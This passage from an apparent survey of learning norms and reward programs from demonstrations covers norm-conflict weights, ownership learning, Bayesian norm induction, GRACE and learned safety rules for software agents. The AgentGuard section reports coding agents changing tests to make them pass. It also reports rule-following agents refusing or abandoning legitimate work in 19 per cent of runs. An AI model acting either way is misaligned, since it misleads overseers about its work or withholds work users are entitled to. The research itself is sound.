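The pothole forces a choice between a norm and a goal, whereas Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution*, study choices between two norms. They define a norm conflict as a situation in which the agent has no chance of satisfying all its norms. Maximising the probability of satisfying them all then does not help the agent choose a policy, because that probability is zero for every policy.

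They return to the violation cost from their earlier work, which is roughly the number of steps spent breaking a norm. Each norm has a weight, and the agent minimises

total cost = w₁ × (violation cost of norm 1) + w₂ × (violation cost of norm 2) + …

The agent can therefore suspend one norm for a few steps while it obeys the others. The new part of the work is learning the weights from behaviour when norms conflict. The algorithm adjusts the weights to minimise the KL divergence between the behaviour they predict and the demonstrations. Multiplying all the weights by the same number changes nothing, so the algorithm makes them add up to one.

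The test uses a 3-by-3 grid. The agent starts in the bottom-left corner, the good cell is the top-left corner, and the bad cell lies directly between them. The agent has two norms, "always be in the good cell" and "never be in the bad cell". One move in five goes in a wrong direction, so even walking beside the bad cell risks entering it. The agent's behavior depends on how much more weight it puts on avoiding the bad cell than on being in the good one.

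| Weight on avoiding the bad cell, relative to reaching the good one | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Below 1.82 | Goes straight through the bad cell |
| 1.82 to 9.5 | Goes round through the centre |
| 9.5 to 14 | Goes round by the far side |
| Above 14 | Gives up on the good cell |

Kasenberg and Scheutz simulated a demonstrator of each type and gave the learner two irrelevant norms as distractions. In the first three cases, the learned weights reproduced the demonstrator's policy exactly. In the last case, the learner put a little weight on an irrelevant norm and chose wrong actions in some cells.

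The learned weights were less accurate. For the demonstrator who went through the centre, the true ratio was 3 and the learned ratio was about 2.1. This made no difference on the test grid, where any ratio from 1.82 to 9.5 leads to the same route. On another map the two ratios could lead to different routes, and the demonstrations give no evidence of which ratio is right. The size of the lava penalty in the first section was uncertain for the same reason.

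The weights here only compare norms with each other. The model has no separate reward, so an agent can't justify breaking a norm to save time unless someone has listed saving time as a norm. The agent can also report which norm it suspended and for how long. Scheutz and Little argue in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that this makes its explanations genuine, because an agent with a single learned reward has no representation of the conflict it resolved.

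Adding up the weights of violations still lets enough small violations outweigh a large one. If avoiding injury has 100 times the weight of keeping quiet, the agent would rather injure someone for one step than make noise for 101. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that how bad it is to break a real moral norm probably doesn't depend mainly on how long the violation lasts. The calculation is also slow, because at every step it considers every set of norms that the agent could suspend, which means 1,024 sets for ten norms and over a million for twenty. Kasenberg and Scheutz consider this impractical for real systems.

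### Learning what belongs to whom

To follow norms about property, a robot has to know both the rules and the facts about who owns what, and it may be unsure of both. Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2019), in *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, built a system that learns the two together. One of its rules is

forbid trash if ownedBy any

which means that the robot must not throw away anything that belongs to anyone. If the robot is 75 per cent sure that a wallet belongs to Alexis, it is also 75 per cent sure that it must not throw the wallet away, and it compares this figure with a threshold that the user sets. Exceptions are stored separately as permissions for particular objects. Blake might let the robot handle all of Blake's things except one favourite pencil.

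The robot learns from corrections. When someone forbids an action, it looks for a general rule that covers this case but few permitted ones. When someone permits an action that a rule forbids, it narrows the rule. People can also state rules directly, and the robot checks these against earlier examples, because someone who says "Don't touch my stuff!" may mean only while they are using it.

A reprimand can also reveal who owns something. Suppose the robot thinks a mug belongs to Casey with probability 0.4 and, independently, to Alexis with probability 0.5. The probability that at least one of them owns it is 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. Someone then stops the robot from throwing the mug away. If ownership is the only thing that makes this forbidden, Bayes' rule gives

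P(Casey owns it | forbidden) = 1 × 0.4 / 0.7 = 0.57

The reprimand might instead mean that the robot's rules are incomplete, and that it must not throw away mugs at all. Tan and colleagues use a rule of thumb to decide whether the robot should revise its rules. If more than 10 per cent of the permissions and prohibitions people have given conflict with the current rules, the robot revises them. Otherwise it keeps the rules and revises its beliefs about ownership.

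They tested the system in simulation with 20 blocks, 15 of which belonged to three people. The system had to learn three rules, one of them about colour. With every permission given and ownership known, the learned rules classified 99.5 per cent of actions correctly. With a quarter of the permissions and uncertain ownership, accuracy was 76 per cent, compared with 58 per cent for assuming that everything is allowed. When the robot had to learn while clearing all the blocks away as rubbish, it made 6.3 mistakes on average. A robot that assumed everything was allowed would have made 15.

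In a demonstration, a real robot learned from one user not to throw away that user's things, and it refused when a second user asked it to discard one. The second user then claimed to be the sole owner, and the robot threw the object away. People have shared ways of settling rival claims, such as asking the other person or looking for a receipt, but the robot had none. Tan and colleagues also note that the robot learns only what it may do itself and has no concept of a rule that applies to everyone.

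### Inferring rules that everyone is assumed to share

In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Tan (2024) start from rules that apply to everyone. A newcomer in their simulations assumes that everyone else knows the same norms and mostly follows them while pursuing their own interests. The newcomer can therefore combine observations of different people, and it treats someone passing up something they want as evidence of a norm.

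The setting is an orchard beside a river. Agents earn a point for each apple they eat. Apples grow back faster where there are other apples nearby, and more slowly as the river gets dirtier. Parts of the ground belong to particular agents, and each agent looks like a cleaner, a farmer or an "egalitarian". Norms take two forms:

- A prohibition consists of a set of actions and a forbidden result. For example, an agent must not move to a tile if the tile has an apple on it and belongs to someone else.
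- An obligation consists of a trigger, a goal and a time limit. If the river is more than 30 per cent dirty, a cleaner must have cleaned it within 20 steps. The agent violates the obligation if the time runs out before it reaches the goal.

The newcomer begins with 68 candidate norms and gives each a probability of 5 per cent. After every action it sees, it updates each one by Bayes' rule:

P(norm | action) ∝ P(action | norm) × P(norm)

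P(action | norm) is proportional to exp(Q), where Q is the action's value to someone who wants apples and loses a point for breaking the norm.

A simplified case with two choices and no later rewards shows how this works. Someone stands next to an apple on a neighbour's land. Without a norm, taking it is worth 1 and walking past is worth 0, so the chance of walking past is 1/(1 + e), or 27 per cent. With the norm, the lost point cancels the apple's value and the chance rises to 50 per cent. Each observation of someone walking past therefore multiplies the odds of the norm by 0.50/0.27, or 1.86. After ten such observations, the norm's probability rises from 5 to 96 per cent, just over the 95 per cent at which the newcomer starts to obey.

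If someone takes the apple, the odds fall only to 0.68 times their previous value. The model allows for violations, unlike Scobee and Sastry's, but in this example it allows for too many. The newcomer would eventually become confident of the norm even if people took the apple 60 per cent of the time, because under the model, people who accept the norm break it half the time. A larger assumed penalty for violations would make the test stricter.

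In the main experiment, a newcomer watched three experienced agents who followed five norms. After 300 steps it had learned 83 per cent of them on average. Oldenburg and Tan compare this with the millions of steps needed by methods that learn habits from punishment, although their newcomer had a list that already contained the correct norms. However, only 32 per cent of the norms it inferred were real, or roughly four true norms and nine false ones. When the experienced agents followed just one norm, this fell to 6 per cent.

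Some of the false norms were near-duplicates of true ones. The newcomer updates each candidate separately, so evidence for "clean the river when it is over 30 per cent dirty" also counts towards the same rule with a limit of 40 per cent. Evaluating whole sets of norms would show that the first rule makes the second unnecessary, but would require comparing far more possibilities.

Others came from coincidence. The newcomer learned that nobody may move when the river is more than 55 per cent dirty. No such norm existed, but the cleaner kept the river from getting that dirty, so nobody ever broke it. Oldenburg and Tan call these "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions". The newcomer also made the opposite mistake and doubted a real norm, the farmer's obligation to pay the cleaner. Its confidence in this norm averaged only 0.4 because the farmer had to chase the cleaner around the orchard to hand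 over the apples and often failed.

One experiment also tested whether norms persisted as agents died and newcomers replaced them. The ban on eating too many apples passed from one generation to the next even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but the obligations died out even with lifespans of 600 steps. Newcomers could learn the ban from every other agent because it applied to all of them, whereas a young cleaner had only one other cleaner to learn from. Agents in this experiment also chose again every ten steps which uncertain norms to follow, so they often abandoned long tasks such as cleaning halfway through, which left the next generation less to learn from.

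### From what people do to what they ought to do

All these methods infer what people must or must not do from what they do. This inference can fail because people often behave alike for reasons unrelated to norms.

Scheutz and Little use a simple rule to infer norms from behaviour. If every demonstrator in a given state took the same action, their learner treats it as obligatory. If demonstrators took different actions, it treats them all as permitted. It forbids any action that no demonstrator took. They tested this in a simulated supermarket, with demonstrations from a program trained to walk to the shopping baskets. The learner marked one direction as obligatory on 278 of the 349 tiles where it had something to decide, though few shoppers would consider these directions duties. A second algorithm, given two complete shopping trips, inferred that shoppers must take a basket, put something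 in it, pay and leave. Only paying is clearly a norm, since the other actions are just part of shopping.

Scheutz and Little acknowledge that an action labeled "obligatory" may just be the best one, and that one labeled "forbidden" may just be inefficient. But a robot that only copies well-behaved shoppers breaks no norms while it learns, whereas an ordinary trial-and-error learner sometimes committed more than 50 violations in a single early shopping trip. The false obligations do little harm while the robot does its own shopping, but they would do more if it had to help someone with an unusual request or started correcting other customers.

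Counting how often people do something is no better as a way to infer norms. *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* (2022) criticises an earlier method for relying on such counts, which are likely to produce many false constraints. An example of a false constraint is the habit of putting the fork down before the spoon, which one method in the previous section mistook for a rule.

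Oldenburg and Tan's test is more demanding because it requires evidence that people are acting against their own interests, which convenience alone would not explain. But the test depends on knowing what people want. Someone who walks past the neighbour's apples may dislike apples or fear the neighbour's dog. The test also misses norms that require no sacrifice. Once everyone drives on the right, a driver who cares only about personal safety will do so too. The learner would then have almost no evidence of a norm, even though driving on the right is one of the most firmly established norms.

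Silent conformity can also create a norm where none existed. Oldenburg and Tan put three newcomers in the orchard with no experienced agents to learn from. Each agent complied with possible norms to test whether they held, and the others took its compliance as evidence that they did. The three soon came to share a set of norms, many of which had no purpose, such as a ban on moving while facing east. The first agent to follow this ban was wrong to think it existed, but by the end all three believed in it and expected the others to comply, so it had become a norm in the ordinary sense. A robot that joins a human group could have the same effect, because people who see it obey an imaginary rule may start to obey the rule too.

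Sanctions are better evidence. If a shopper who skips the basket gets no reaction but one who skips the checkout is stopped at the door, then using the checkout is clearly a norm and using a basket is not. Oldenburg and Tan's agents never punish one another, but *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds a test around sanctions. A newcomer spends 200 steps in a simulated café, shop or post office with a hidden norm, such as a particular shape of queue or a door that only some groups may use. Whenever anyone breaks the norm, a red cross appears on them. The norms are arbitrary so that a language model can't succeed by recalling familiar customs.

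The newcomer then has to complete new tasks in which the shortest route always breaks the norm. The language models tested included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and the best of them finished the task without a violation 55.3 per cent of the time. The models sometimes corrected themselves after they were sanctioned, but they learned little from seeing others obey the norm or get punished. Extra training barely improved this.

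Real sanctions are much harder to interpret than a red cross that appears immediately after every violation. They may come late, be as subtle as a raised eyebrow, or fall only on unpopular people. Where everyone complies, there are no sanctions to observe, so Li and colleagues had to include at least one rule-breaker in every simulation to give the newcomer something to learn from. A norm that everyone follows can therefore look exactly like a habit that everyone happens to share, unless the learner asks someone or breaks the norm to see what happens.

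The opposite problem arises when a rule exists but people commonly ignore it. Baert, Leroux and Simoens, in *Learning Logic Constraints from Demonstration* (2023), tested this in a simulation where the shortest route crosses a forbidden area, and made some of the demonstrators take that shortcut. Their method finds places where a reward-seeking agent would go but demonstrators rarely do, then trains a small neural network from which they can read off a rule. The last column gives the overlap between the learned and true forbidden areas, where 1 is a perfect match.

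| Demonstrators who ignored the rule | Learned forbidden area | Overlap with the true area |
|---|---|---|
| None | x < 10.9 and y > 7.6 | 0.86 |
| 10% | x < 11 and y > 6.2 | 0.81 |
| 20% | x < 10 and y > 4.4 | 0.67 |
| 30% | x < 10 and y > 13.8 | 0.40 |

Baert and colleagues conclude that the method copes with up to 20 per cent of violators, though at that level a third of the combined area is wrong. At 30 per cent, the method treats the shortcut as normal behaviour, and most of the forbidden area disappears. On many roads, more than 30 per cent of drivers exceed the speed limit, so a learner that watched them would infer a higher limit. That limit might accurately describe what drivers expect of one another, but it would be wrong about the law and would not show which of the two speeds is safe.

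Sanctions don't solve this, because groups also punish people for doing the right thing. Suppose nurses on a hospital ward who report a colleague's mistake always get the worst shifts, and the others have learned to keep quiet. Their silence passes every test for a norm in this section, because the nurses all behave the same way, they do so against their own wish to protect patients, and anyone who speaks up is punished. A learner that inferred the rule "do not report a colleague's mistakes" would describe the ward correctly, but a robot that obeyed the rule would help hide the mistakes.

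## Synthesizing reward programs from demonstrations

A reward program is code that takes in a state or a trajectory and returns a number, which a robot then learns to maximize. The rules in the previous section mostly sort behaviour into permitted and forbidden. A reward program can do this too, but it can also do arithmetic, remember earlier events and give partial credit.

In ordinary programming by example, a person supplies inputs and their correct outputs. Someone might type "Ada Lovelace" in one spreadsheet column and "A. Lovelace" in the next, and the computer searches for a program that turns the first into the second. It tests each candidate by running it on the input and comparing the result with the correct output.

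A demonstration, such as a recording of someone walking round lava, gives a reward program's input but not the number it should return. Zhou and Li (2022), in *Programmatic Reward Design by Example*, assume that the unknown program would reward the demonstrated behaviour more than any alternative. To test a candidate program, the learner works out how someone pursuing its reward would behave and compares that with the demonstrations. This can mean training a new policy for each candidate, and many candidates will pass the test.

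### Filling in the numbers

Zhou and Li make the search manageable by having a person write a sketch, which is most of the program with some constants left blank. The learner fills in these "holes" from demonstrations. In one task, a robot on an 8-by-8 grid has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a green tile. The sketch lists the events that matter and has five holes for their rewards, including those for reaching the goal, picking up the key and dropping the key before using it.

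A careless choice of numbers can ruin the program. If picking up the key earns 4 points and dropping it costs 1, the robot gains 3 points each time it does both, so it will do this for ever and never open the door. The person can rule this out by adding constraints on the holes:

reward for picking up the key + reward for dropping it unused ≤ 0

every other reward ≤ reward for reaching the goal

Penalties can also be too large. A heavy penalty for closing the door may teach a half-trained robot to avoid the door altogether.

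Infinitely many values satisfy the constraints, and the demonstrations help to choose among them. Zhou and Li use the maximum-entropy model, with the program's total as the reward, and look for a program whose trajectories a neural network can't tell apart from the demonstrations. The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Train a policy for a while on the reward from the best program so far, and record its trajectories.
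2. Draw several sets of hole values from a normal distribution.
3. Train the network to distinguish the policy's trajectories from the demonstrations.
4. Shift the distribution towards hole values that make the network confuse the two, with a penalty if the best values break the person's constraints.

The method can score every candidate on the same recorded trajectories because it gives more weight to the trajectories that the candidate's reward makes more likely. It therefore needs only one policy.

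With ten demonstrations of the key task, Zhou and Li's method trained a successful robot, while GAIL earned almost no reward. GAIL is a widely used neural method that trains a network to distinguish the learner's behaviour from the demonstrator's, and rewards the learner when the network confuses the two. Zhou and Li's method did just as well with one demonstration. Programs learned on small maps also worked on larger ones, such as a 16-by-16 version of the key task. A harder task, in a maze with locked and obstructed rooms, needed more demonstrations. Six worked about as well as ten, but performance dropped sharply with fewer than six.

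Much of this success probably comes from the sketch. A person had already listed the subtasks, supplied predicates such as "unlocked the door", and closed the worst loophole, whereas GAIL had to infer everything from the demonstrations. Comparing the learned program with one whose holes a person filled in by hand would show how much the demonstrations add.

### Asking people for their reasons

Modak, Patton and colleagues (2024), in *SYNAPSE*, have a language model write the sketch from the user's own explanation. They study preferences that differ from person to person, such as where a taxi should let a passenger out. The user drives a robot to a good spot with a joystick and explains the choice. Suppose the user likes a spot because it is on the sidewalk, blocks nobody's way and is far from a parked car and a pedestrian. The language model (GPT-4) turns this into a condition:

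is_on(sidewalk) and not in_way() and is_far(car) and is_far(person)

The system then builds the condition into a program written in a small language designed for this purpose. The program is a set of nested if-then-else tests that end in a verdict such as "good" or "bad". Neural networks find the people, cars and sidewalks in the camera image. If the system has no definition of "in the way", it asks the user for one.

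The explanation doesn't specify how far "far" is, so the sketch has holes for the distances, and a constraint solver fills them from the demonstrations. If the user chose a spot 4 metres from the nearest car, "far" can't require more than 4 metres. Only a spot that the user rejected could show that 2 metres is too close. When demonstrations conflict, the solver satisfies as many as it can. This is closer to ordinary programming by example than Zhou and Li's method, because each demonstration comes with its output, the verdict "good". The learner can test a candidate program by running it on the images, without training a policy.

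Modak and colleagues tested the programs on photographs of a university campus. For the pulling-over task, SYNAPSE learned from 29 demonstrations, while the neural networks had 224 labelled images. The table shows the overlap between the area each method marked as good and the area people labelled as good, where 100 per cent is a perfect match.

| Task | SYNAPSE, familiar part of campus | SYNAPSE, new part | Best other method, new part |
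|---|---|---|---|
| Pulling over in an emergency | 54% | 50% | 30% |
| Dropping off a passenger | 62% | 63% | 34% |
| Parking | 35% | 27% | 22% |

The paper's main figures for the new area are higher, at 74, 81 and 63 per cent, because they also average in the overlap for unsuitable areas. That overlap is about 98 per cent for SYNAPSE on every task. Even so, the programs worked much better in new places than the neural networks. The network that best matched the parking labels in training fell from 44 per cent to 3.5 per cent in the new area.

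Asking the user questions also matters. When the language model had to guess what the user's terms meant instead of asking, the average score for pulling over fell from 76 to 64 per cent. In another test, ten people taught the system how they like a table set, and each gave their highest ratings to the program learned from their own examples.

However, the prohibitions in these programs come from the user's words, and the demonstrations only set the distances. If a user always kept clear of fire hydrants but never mentioned them, the program would have no rule about hydrants.

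### Letting a language model write the whole program

In *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026), a language model reads the demonstrations and writes several Python functions, without needing the sketch or the explanation. Each function takes a state and returns a reward, and an evolutionary search then improves the functions. Cho and colleagues search for formulas in a similar way, but their genetic algorithm makes random changes, whereas the language model in *GRACE* makes changes using information about what went wrong.

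The search needs a measure of how good each program is. GRACE uses

fitness(r) = average of log D(s) over demonstrated states + average of log(1 − D(s)) over negative states

D(s) = exp(r(s)) / [exp(r(s)) + π(a | s)]

where r(s) is the program's reward for state s, and π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes action a there. D(s) acts as an estimate of the probability that the state came from a demonstrator. The negative states come at first from an agent that acts at random. If π is 0.25 everywhere, a program that gives 2 points to demonstrated states and −4 to negative ones has a fitness of −0.10, close to the maximum of zero. A program that gives 2 points to every state has a fitness of −3.45.

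In each generation, the method picks programs to modify with probability proportional to exp(fitness). It sends the language model each program's code, a random sample of the states that the program scored badly, and the reward the program gave each state. The language model returns a corrected version. The method then keeps the fittest programs, old or new, and repeats. In one run, the first version used the wrong number for yellow objects and had no code for boxes. The language model had fixed both by the tenth generation.

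After the search, GRACE can train a policy on the best program and add the policy's trajectories to the negative examples. As in Cho and colleagues' method, any loophole that the policy exploits then counts against the program, and the language model has to close it. The negative labels become less accurate as the policy improves, because a good policy does many of the same things as the demonstrator. Sapora and colleagues repeated this step ten times for MuJoCo, a set of simulated robots. They skipped it in their other two test settings, BabyAI and Android, because they judged it unnecessary.

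### How well GRACE's programs work

BabyAI is a set of grid puzzles with instructions such as "go to the red ball". GRACE had 8 demonstrations per task and GAIL had 2,000. The table shows how often policies trained on each learned reward, or on the true reward, succeeded.

| Task | GRACE | GAIL | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball | 1.00 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Open two doors | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
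| Go to a door | 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.74 |
| Many tasks with one reward | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| Open the door that matches the key (new) | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| Place an object between two others (new) | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Sort two balls into the right rooms (new) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A robot trained on GRACE's reward programs can outperform one trained on the true reward because the true reward is given only for success, while the programs also give partial credit, for example for moving closer to the target.

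The comparison of 8 demonstrations with 2,000 overstates GRACE's advantage. Its programs read exact codes for every object and colour on the grid, while GAIL's reward network worked from images. The language model may also have seen BabyAI's public code in training. Sapora and colleagues wrote the three new tasks to guard against this. On two of them, even the true reward barely trained the policy, so they are weak tests of the learned rewards. GRACE fell furthest behind the true reward on the third, which involves a door that matches the key.

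This happened even though the programs reached perfect accuracy on held-out examples from all 20 tasks, meaning they gave every demonstrated goal state a higher reward than every negative state. A program can pass that test and still train a policy badly if it gives too little guidance on the way to the goal, or if the policy reaches states unlike any in the examples.

On the simulated robots, GRACE roughly matched or beat the neural methods for Hopper, Walker and Ant. For Humanoid, which has the most complicated state, it scored lower than both GAIL with 200 demonstrations (6,521) and training on the true reward (6,455). GRACE scored 5,809 with GPT-4o and 5,921 with the open model Qwen3-Coder-30B. Sapora and colleagues suspect that the language models struggled with long lists of numbers. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so a newer model might do better. Each robot required about 2,000 language model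 calls in addition to policy training.

The comments in the published program for Hopper describe a strong bonus when either of the first two numbers in the state is negative, but the code subtracts 2.5 points for each unit below zero and 2 points for each unit above. It therefore penalises negative values slightly more than positive ones, and anyone who relied on the comments would have misunderstood it. The code was evidently still good enough, since GRACE's Hopper policies averaged 2,143, close to the 2,212 from the true reward.

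The Android test is the closest to everyday use, but its accuracy result is limited evidence that GRACE learned the right goal. The positive examples were 28 recordings of people setting a timer or using a stopwatch in a phone's Clock app. The roughly 800 negative examples came from other apps such as Calculator, Calendar and Settings. GRACE's accuracy was perfect, but a program that only checked whether the Clock app was open could also have separated the two sets. None of the recordings from other apps could show someone setting the timer to the wrong time. The language model could move screens it considered unnecessary from the positive set to the negative one. This may have added some harder cases, but those labels were the model's own guesses. Sapora and colleagues also trained policies on these rewards and measured their success on three clock tasks in a phone simulator. That is a better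 test of whether the programs describe the right goal, but not of what else a policy might do while pursuing it.

### Goals without prohibitions

The published timer program gives 0.2 points for opening the Timer tab, up to 0.7 for typing the first digits correctly and 100 for the correct time. It has no penalties, so a phone agent that deleted all the user's alarms before setting the timer would still earn 100 points. The program reads only the current screen, so it would have to store the list of alarms from an earlier screen to detect the deletion. It also gives the full reward before the timer has been started.

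The robot and the lava show how easy it is to overlook a missing prohibition. Suppose all the demonstrators walk round the lava, and a learner returns this program:

```python
def reward(tile):
    points = -0.5            # cost of a step
    if tile == "yellow":
        points += 12         # recharge
    return points
```

Each line is correct, but on the map from the first section this program makes the route through the lava worth 10 points and the detour worth 9. The missing lines are:

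```python
    if tile == "red":
        points -= 100        # lava
```

GRACE's method for BabyAI would give the learner little reason to add them. It treats only the last state of each demonstration as positive, so the ordinary tiles on the detour count as negative, just like the lava. The first program already has perfect accuracy because it ranks yellow above everything else. If every demonstrated tile counted as positive, the lava would stand out because no demonstrators stepped on it, but so would every other tile they had no reason to visit.

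Training a policy on the program would help separate the two. The policy would walk straight through the lava, so the lava tile would appear among the negative examples, on a route that the program scored higher than the demonstrators' routes. We would still have to guess the size of the penalty.

Sapora and colleagues report similar omissions. In the two-door task, the language model often wrote a reward that ignored the order in which the robot opened the doors. In the sorting task, it sometimes rewarded the robot for picking up both balls and dropping them anywhere. They point out that one relevant negative example would fix either mistake, but someone has to notice the mistake first, or a policy has to exploit it.

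People supplied the clearest prohibitions in these three projects. A person wrote the constraint on dropping the key, and SYNAPSE's users explained what they wanted to keep away from. GRACE's Hopper program contains penalties learned from examples, after ten rounds of learning from a policy's mistakes, but they apply to unnamed quantities such as "feature 7". They also describe how the policy differed from the expert at the time, which may not be something the expert was trying to avoid.

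### Safety rules for software agents

Software agents that run commands and edit files leave detailed logs, which people can label as safe or unsafe. In 2026, several groups used such labeled logs to learn prohibitions directly.

*AutoSpec* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) starts with rules that experts wrote and revises them using labelled logs. Each rule is a combination of predicates that marks an action as unsafe. The method collects the safe logs that the rules flag and the unsafe logs that they miss. It then uses ILASP, the program that Baert used to learn traffic rules, to find predicates that separate the two groups. It uses these predicates to add a condition, an exception or a new rule, or it removes a condition, and it keeps the revision that scores best.

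In one example, the original rule flags every direct network call. It wrongly flags nine scripts that use a package manager, which is a tool for installing software, and it misses a script that steals login details by calling the network indirectly. After two revisions, the rule is:

flag if (network call and not package manager) or (reads credentials and contacts an external host)

This is a prohibition with a written exception, like "stay on the road unless a pothole blocks it" in the previous section.

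For agents that run code, the experts' rules flagged 31 safe logs and missed one unsafe log, while the revised rules flagged two safe logs and missed no unsafe ones. For simulated household robots, the experts' rules missed 35 of 52 unsafe logs, while the revised rules missed three and flagged four safe logs. Ma and colleagues present these as results on unseen logs, but the whole dataset contains only 52 unsafe household logs, so some of them presumably guided the revisions too.

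A separate test on 30 per cent of the logs gives a better idea of how the rules generalise. The F1 score, which is 1 when the rules flag every unsafe log and no safe ones, was 0.96 for code and 0.84 for household robots. The code logs may be easier to classify than real ones, because the researchers had a language model write safe examples that avoided triggering the security predicates.

AutoSpec can only combine predicates already in its library, which has 16 to 24 for each domain. Language models may be able to supply more. In *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces*, Memery and Subr (2026) use a language model to write small programs that detect events such as a ball rolling over an obstacle. Their search favours detectors that respond similarly to similar recordings and add something the existing detectors miss. However, they generate reward programs from goals that people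 state in words, not from demonstrations.

*AgentGuard* (Dai and Wang, 2026) starts without any expert rules. It condenses 461 recorded failures of coding agents into 15 rules, each with a trigger, a forbidden action, any exceptions and a safe alternative. For example, when a test reveals a bug, the agent should fix the code. It must not change the test to make it pass, unless the task is to correct the test.

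They tried the rules on 100 new tasks, using Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5. With the rules, the agent did something improper in 27 per cent of runs, down from 69 per cent, and fully succeeded in 35 per cent, up from 22 per cent. But it refused or abandoned legitimate work in 19 per cent of runs, which never happened without the rules. Every task included a step meant to provoke bad behaviour, so the results may not hold for ordinary work. The reviewers could also see which runs used the rules. The rules are English instructions, closer to the written principles in the next section than to code, and nothing stops the agent from ignoring them.

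Learned rules can also add little to what people have already built. In *SHE* (Qu, Mao and colleagues, 2026), a language model analyses an agent's failures and revises four parts of the software around the agent: its general instructions, a bank of safety rules, notes on past failures and a policy for using tools. On the benchmark that guided the revisions, 34.6 per cent of attacks succeeded against an agent with no defences, 8.6 per cent with the starting version of the four parts, and 5.5 per cent after the revisions. Restoring the original rule bank while keeping the other revisions raised the figure only to 6.4 per cent. Undoing the revisions to any one of the other three parts had a larger effect.

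Rules that a language model proposes can also be too narrow or too vague. In *AIR* (2026), GPT-5 wrote safety rules from three developer-written examples and a sample of risky tasks. The rules worked well overall, but some fitted only the sampled tasks and others were too abstract to apply reliably. The test for code agents was fairly easy, because tasks within each risk category were so similar that one rule often covered them all.

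Language models can suggest a sensible rule from very few examples because they already encode a great deal about what people usually want. This prior information also makes it hard to tell whether a rule came from the examples at all. For example, a model given eight recordings of office workers taking the stairs past an empty lift might write a rule that reserves the lift for people who can't use the stairs. That norm is plausible and fits every recording, but the workers may have taken the stairs because the lift was out of order.

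## Extracting written principles from human preferences

The neural reward models used to train language models learn from people's choices between pairs of written answers. A readable rule that predicted the same choices would need predicates. In most of the earlier sections, people supplied these, such as whether a tile is yellow or whether a log contains a network call. Nobody has a list like that for text, and no simple program can tell whether an answer is polite or leaves out something important.

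One way round this is to write the rule in English and have a language model apply it. In constitutional AI, a method for training language models, people write a short list of principles, called a constitution, and a language model uses the list to judge answers. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, run this process backwards. They start from the choices and look for the list c that makes

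agreement(p, p_M(c))

as large as possible, with at most n principles in the list. Here p stands for the choices people made, p_M(c) for the choices that a language model M makes when it follows the list, and agreement is the percentage of pairs on which the two match.

### From choices to a list

Their method has five steps:

1. Show a language model one pair of answers and the person's choice, and ask for rules that might explain it. Each rule has at most ten words and begins "Select the response that". A second prompt asks only for bad traits, because one prompt rarely produced both kinds.
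2. Group rules with similar meanings.
3. Keep one rule from each group at random.
4. Test each remaining rule on the whole dataset. For every pair, the language model votes for the first answer or the second, or marks the rule as irrelevant.
5. Discard rules that are relevant to less than 10 per cent of the pairs. Rank the others by correct votes minus incorrect votes and keep the top few, usually five.

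The ranking favours rules that are accurate and apply often. In AlpacaEval, a dataset of human choices between language model answers, "provides a numbered list format" applied to 12 per cent of pairs and was right in 73 per cent of those. "Is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" applied to 80 per cent but was right in only 52 per cent of those. For every 1,000 pairs, the first rule gains about 57 votes and the second about 35.

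Testing the rules matters more than any other step. When Findeis and colleagues skipped it and picked rules at random, agreement in one experiment fell from 66 to 41 per cent, which is worse than chance.

### How well the lists reproduce the choices

The table compares a language model picking the better answer on its own with the same model following an extracted list of principles. The model is GPT-3.5 Turbo for the first three datasets, which are artificial, and GPT-4o for the others. PRISM contains choices by people from many countries, and each group consists of people born in one region.

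| Choices to reproduce | Pairs used to extract the list | Agreement without the list | Agreement with the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats over dogs, green over blue, lemon over raspberry | 30 | 38% | 87% |
| Truthful, helpful and polite answers | 30 | 100% | 92% |
| The same, with every choice reversed | 30 | 0% | 84% |
| AlpacaEval | 65 | 73% | 68% |
| AlpacaEval, with every choice reversed | 65 | 27% | 66% |
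| PRISM, group A | 30 | 58% | 77% |
| PRISM, group B | 80 | 57% | 61% |

GPT-4o agreed with the ordinary AlpacaEval choices slightly less often when it was given the list. Findeis and colleagues expected no improvement, because GPT-4o's training had already given it similar preferences. The 68 per cent agreement is therefore no evidence that the list captured any of the preferences behind those choices.

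The reversed choices are a better test, since GPT-4o has to go against its default choices. Even here, the list may work partly as a signal to pick the worse answer. Findeis and colleagues suspect that a few such rules can bring out an "opposite persona", so that the model also makes opposite choices on pairs the rules don't cover. Reversing the choices GPT-4o makes without a list gives 72 per cent.

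The invented tastes avoid this problem, because neither the model's own choices nor their reverse comes close to 87 per cent. However, this experiment and the PRISM experiments tested each list on the same pairs that produced it, and only the AlpacaEval figures come from new pairs.

The PRISM lists did differ between the groups. Group A's lists favoured concise answers, while group B's often favoured more detail. Group A's lists matched only 38 per cent of group B's choices.

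Findeis and colleagues also fine-tuned PairRM, a small neural reward model, on the same AlpacaEval pairs. It reached 69 per cent on the ordinary choices, about the same as the list, but only 38 per cent on the reversed ones. With 324 training pairs, PairRM reached 50 per cent on the reversed choices, while the list reached 61 per cent. A few hundred pairs are too few to overcome a reward model's earlier training, and Findeis and colleagues say that a reward model trained on much more data might beat their method.

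### Learned rubrics against neural reward models

In *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025) made that comparison with reward models trained on millions of pairs. For each pair, a language model writes a rubric, or list of marking criteria, that might explain the choice. If a judge using the rubric picks the wrong answer, the model revises it, up to ten times.

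This produces many near-duplicates. To remove them, Xie and colleagues turn each criterion into a vector, so that criteria with similar meanings point in similar directions, and look for a set that maximises

C = ½ log det(I + EᵀE / (ε²m))

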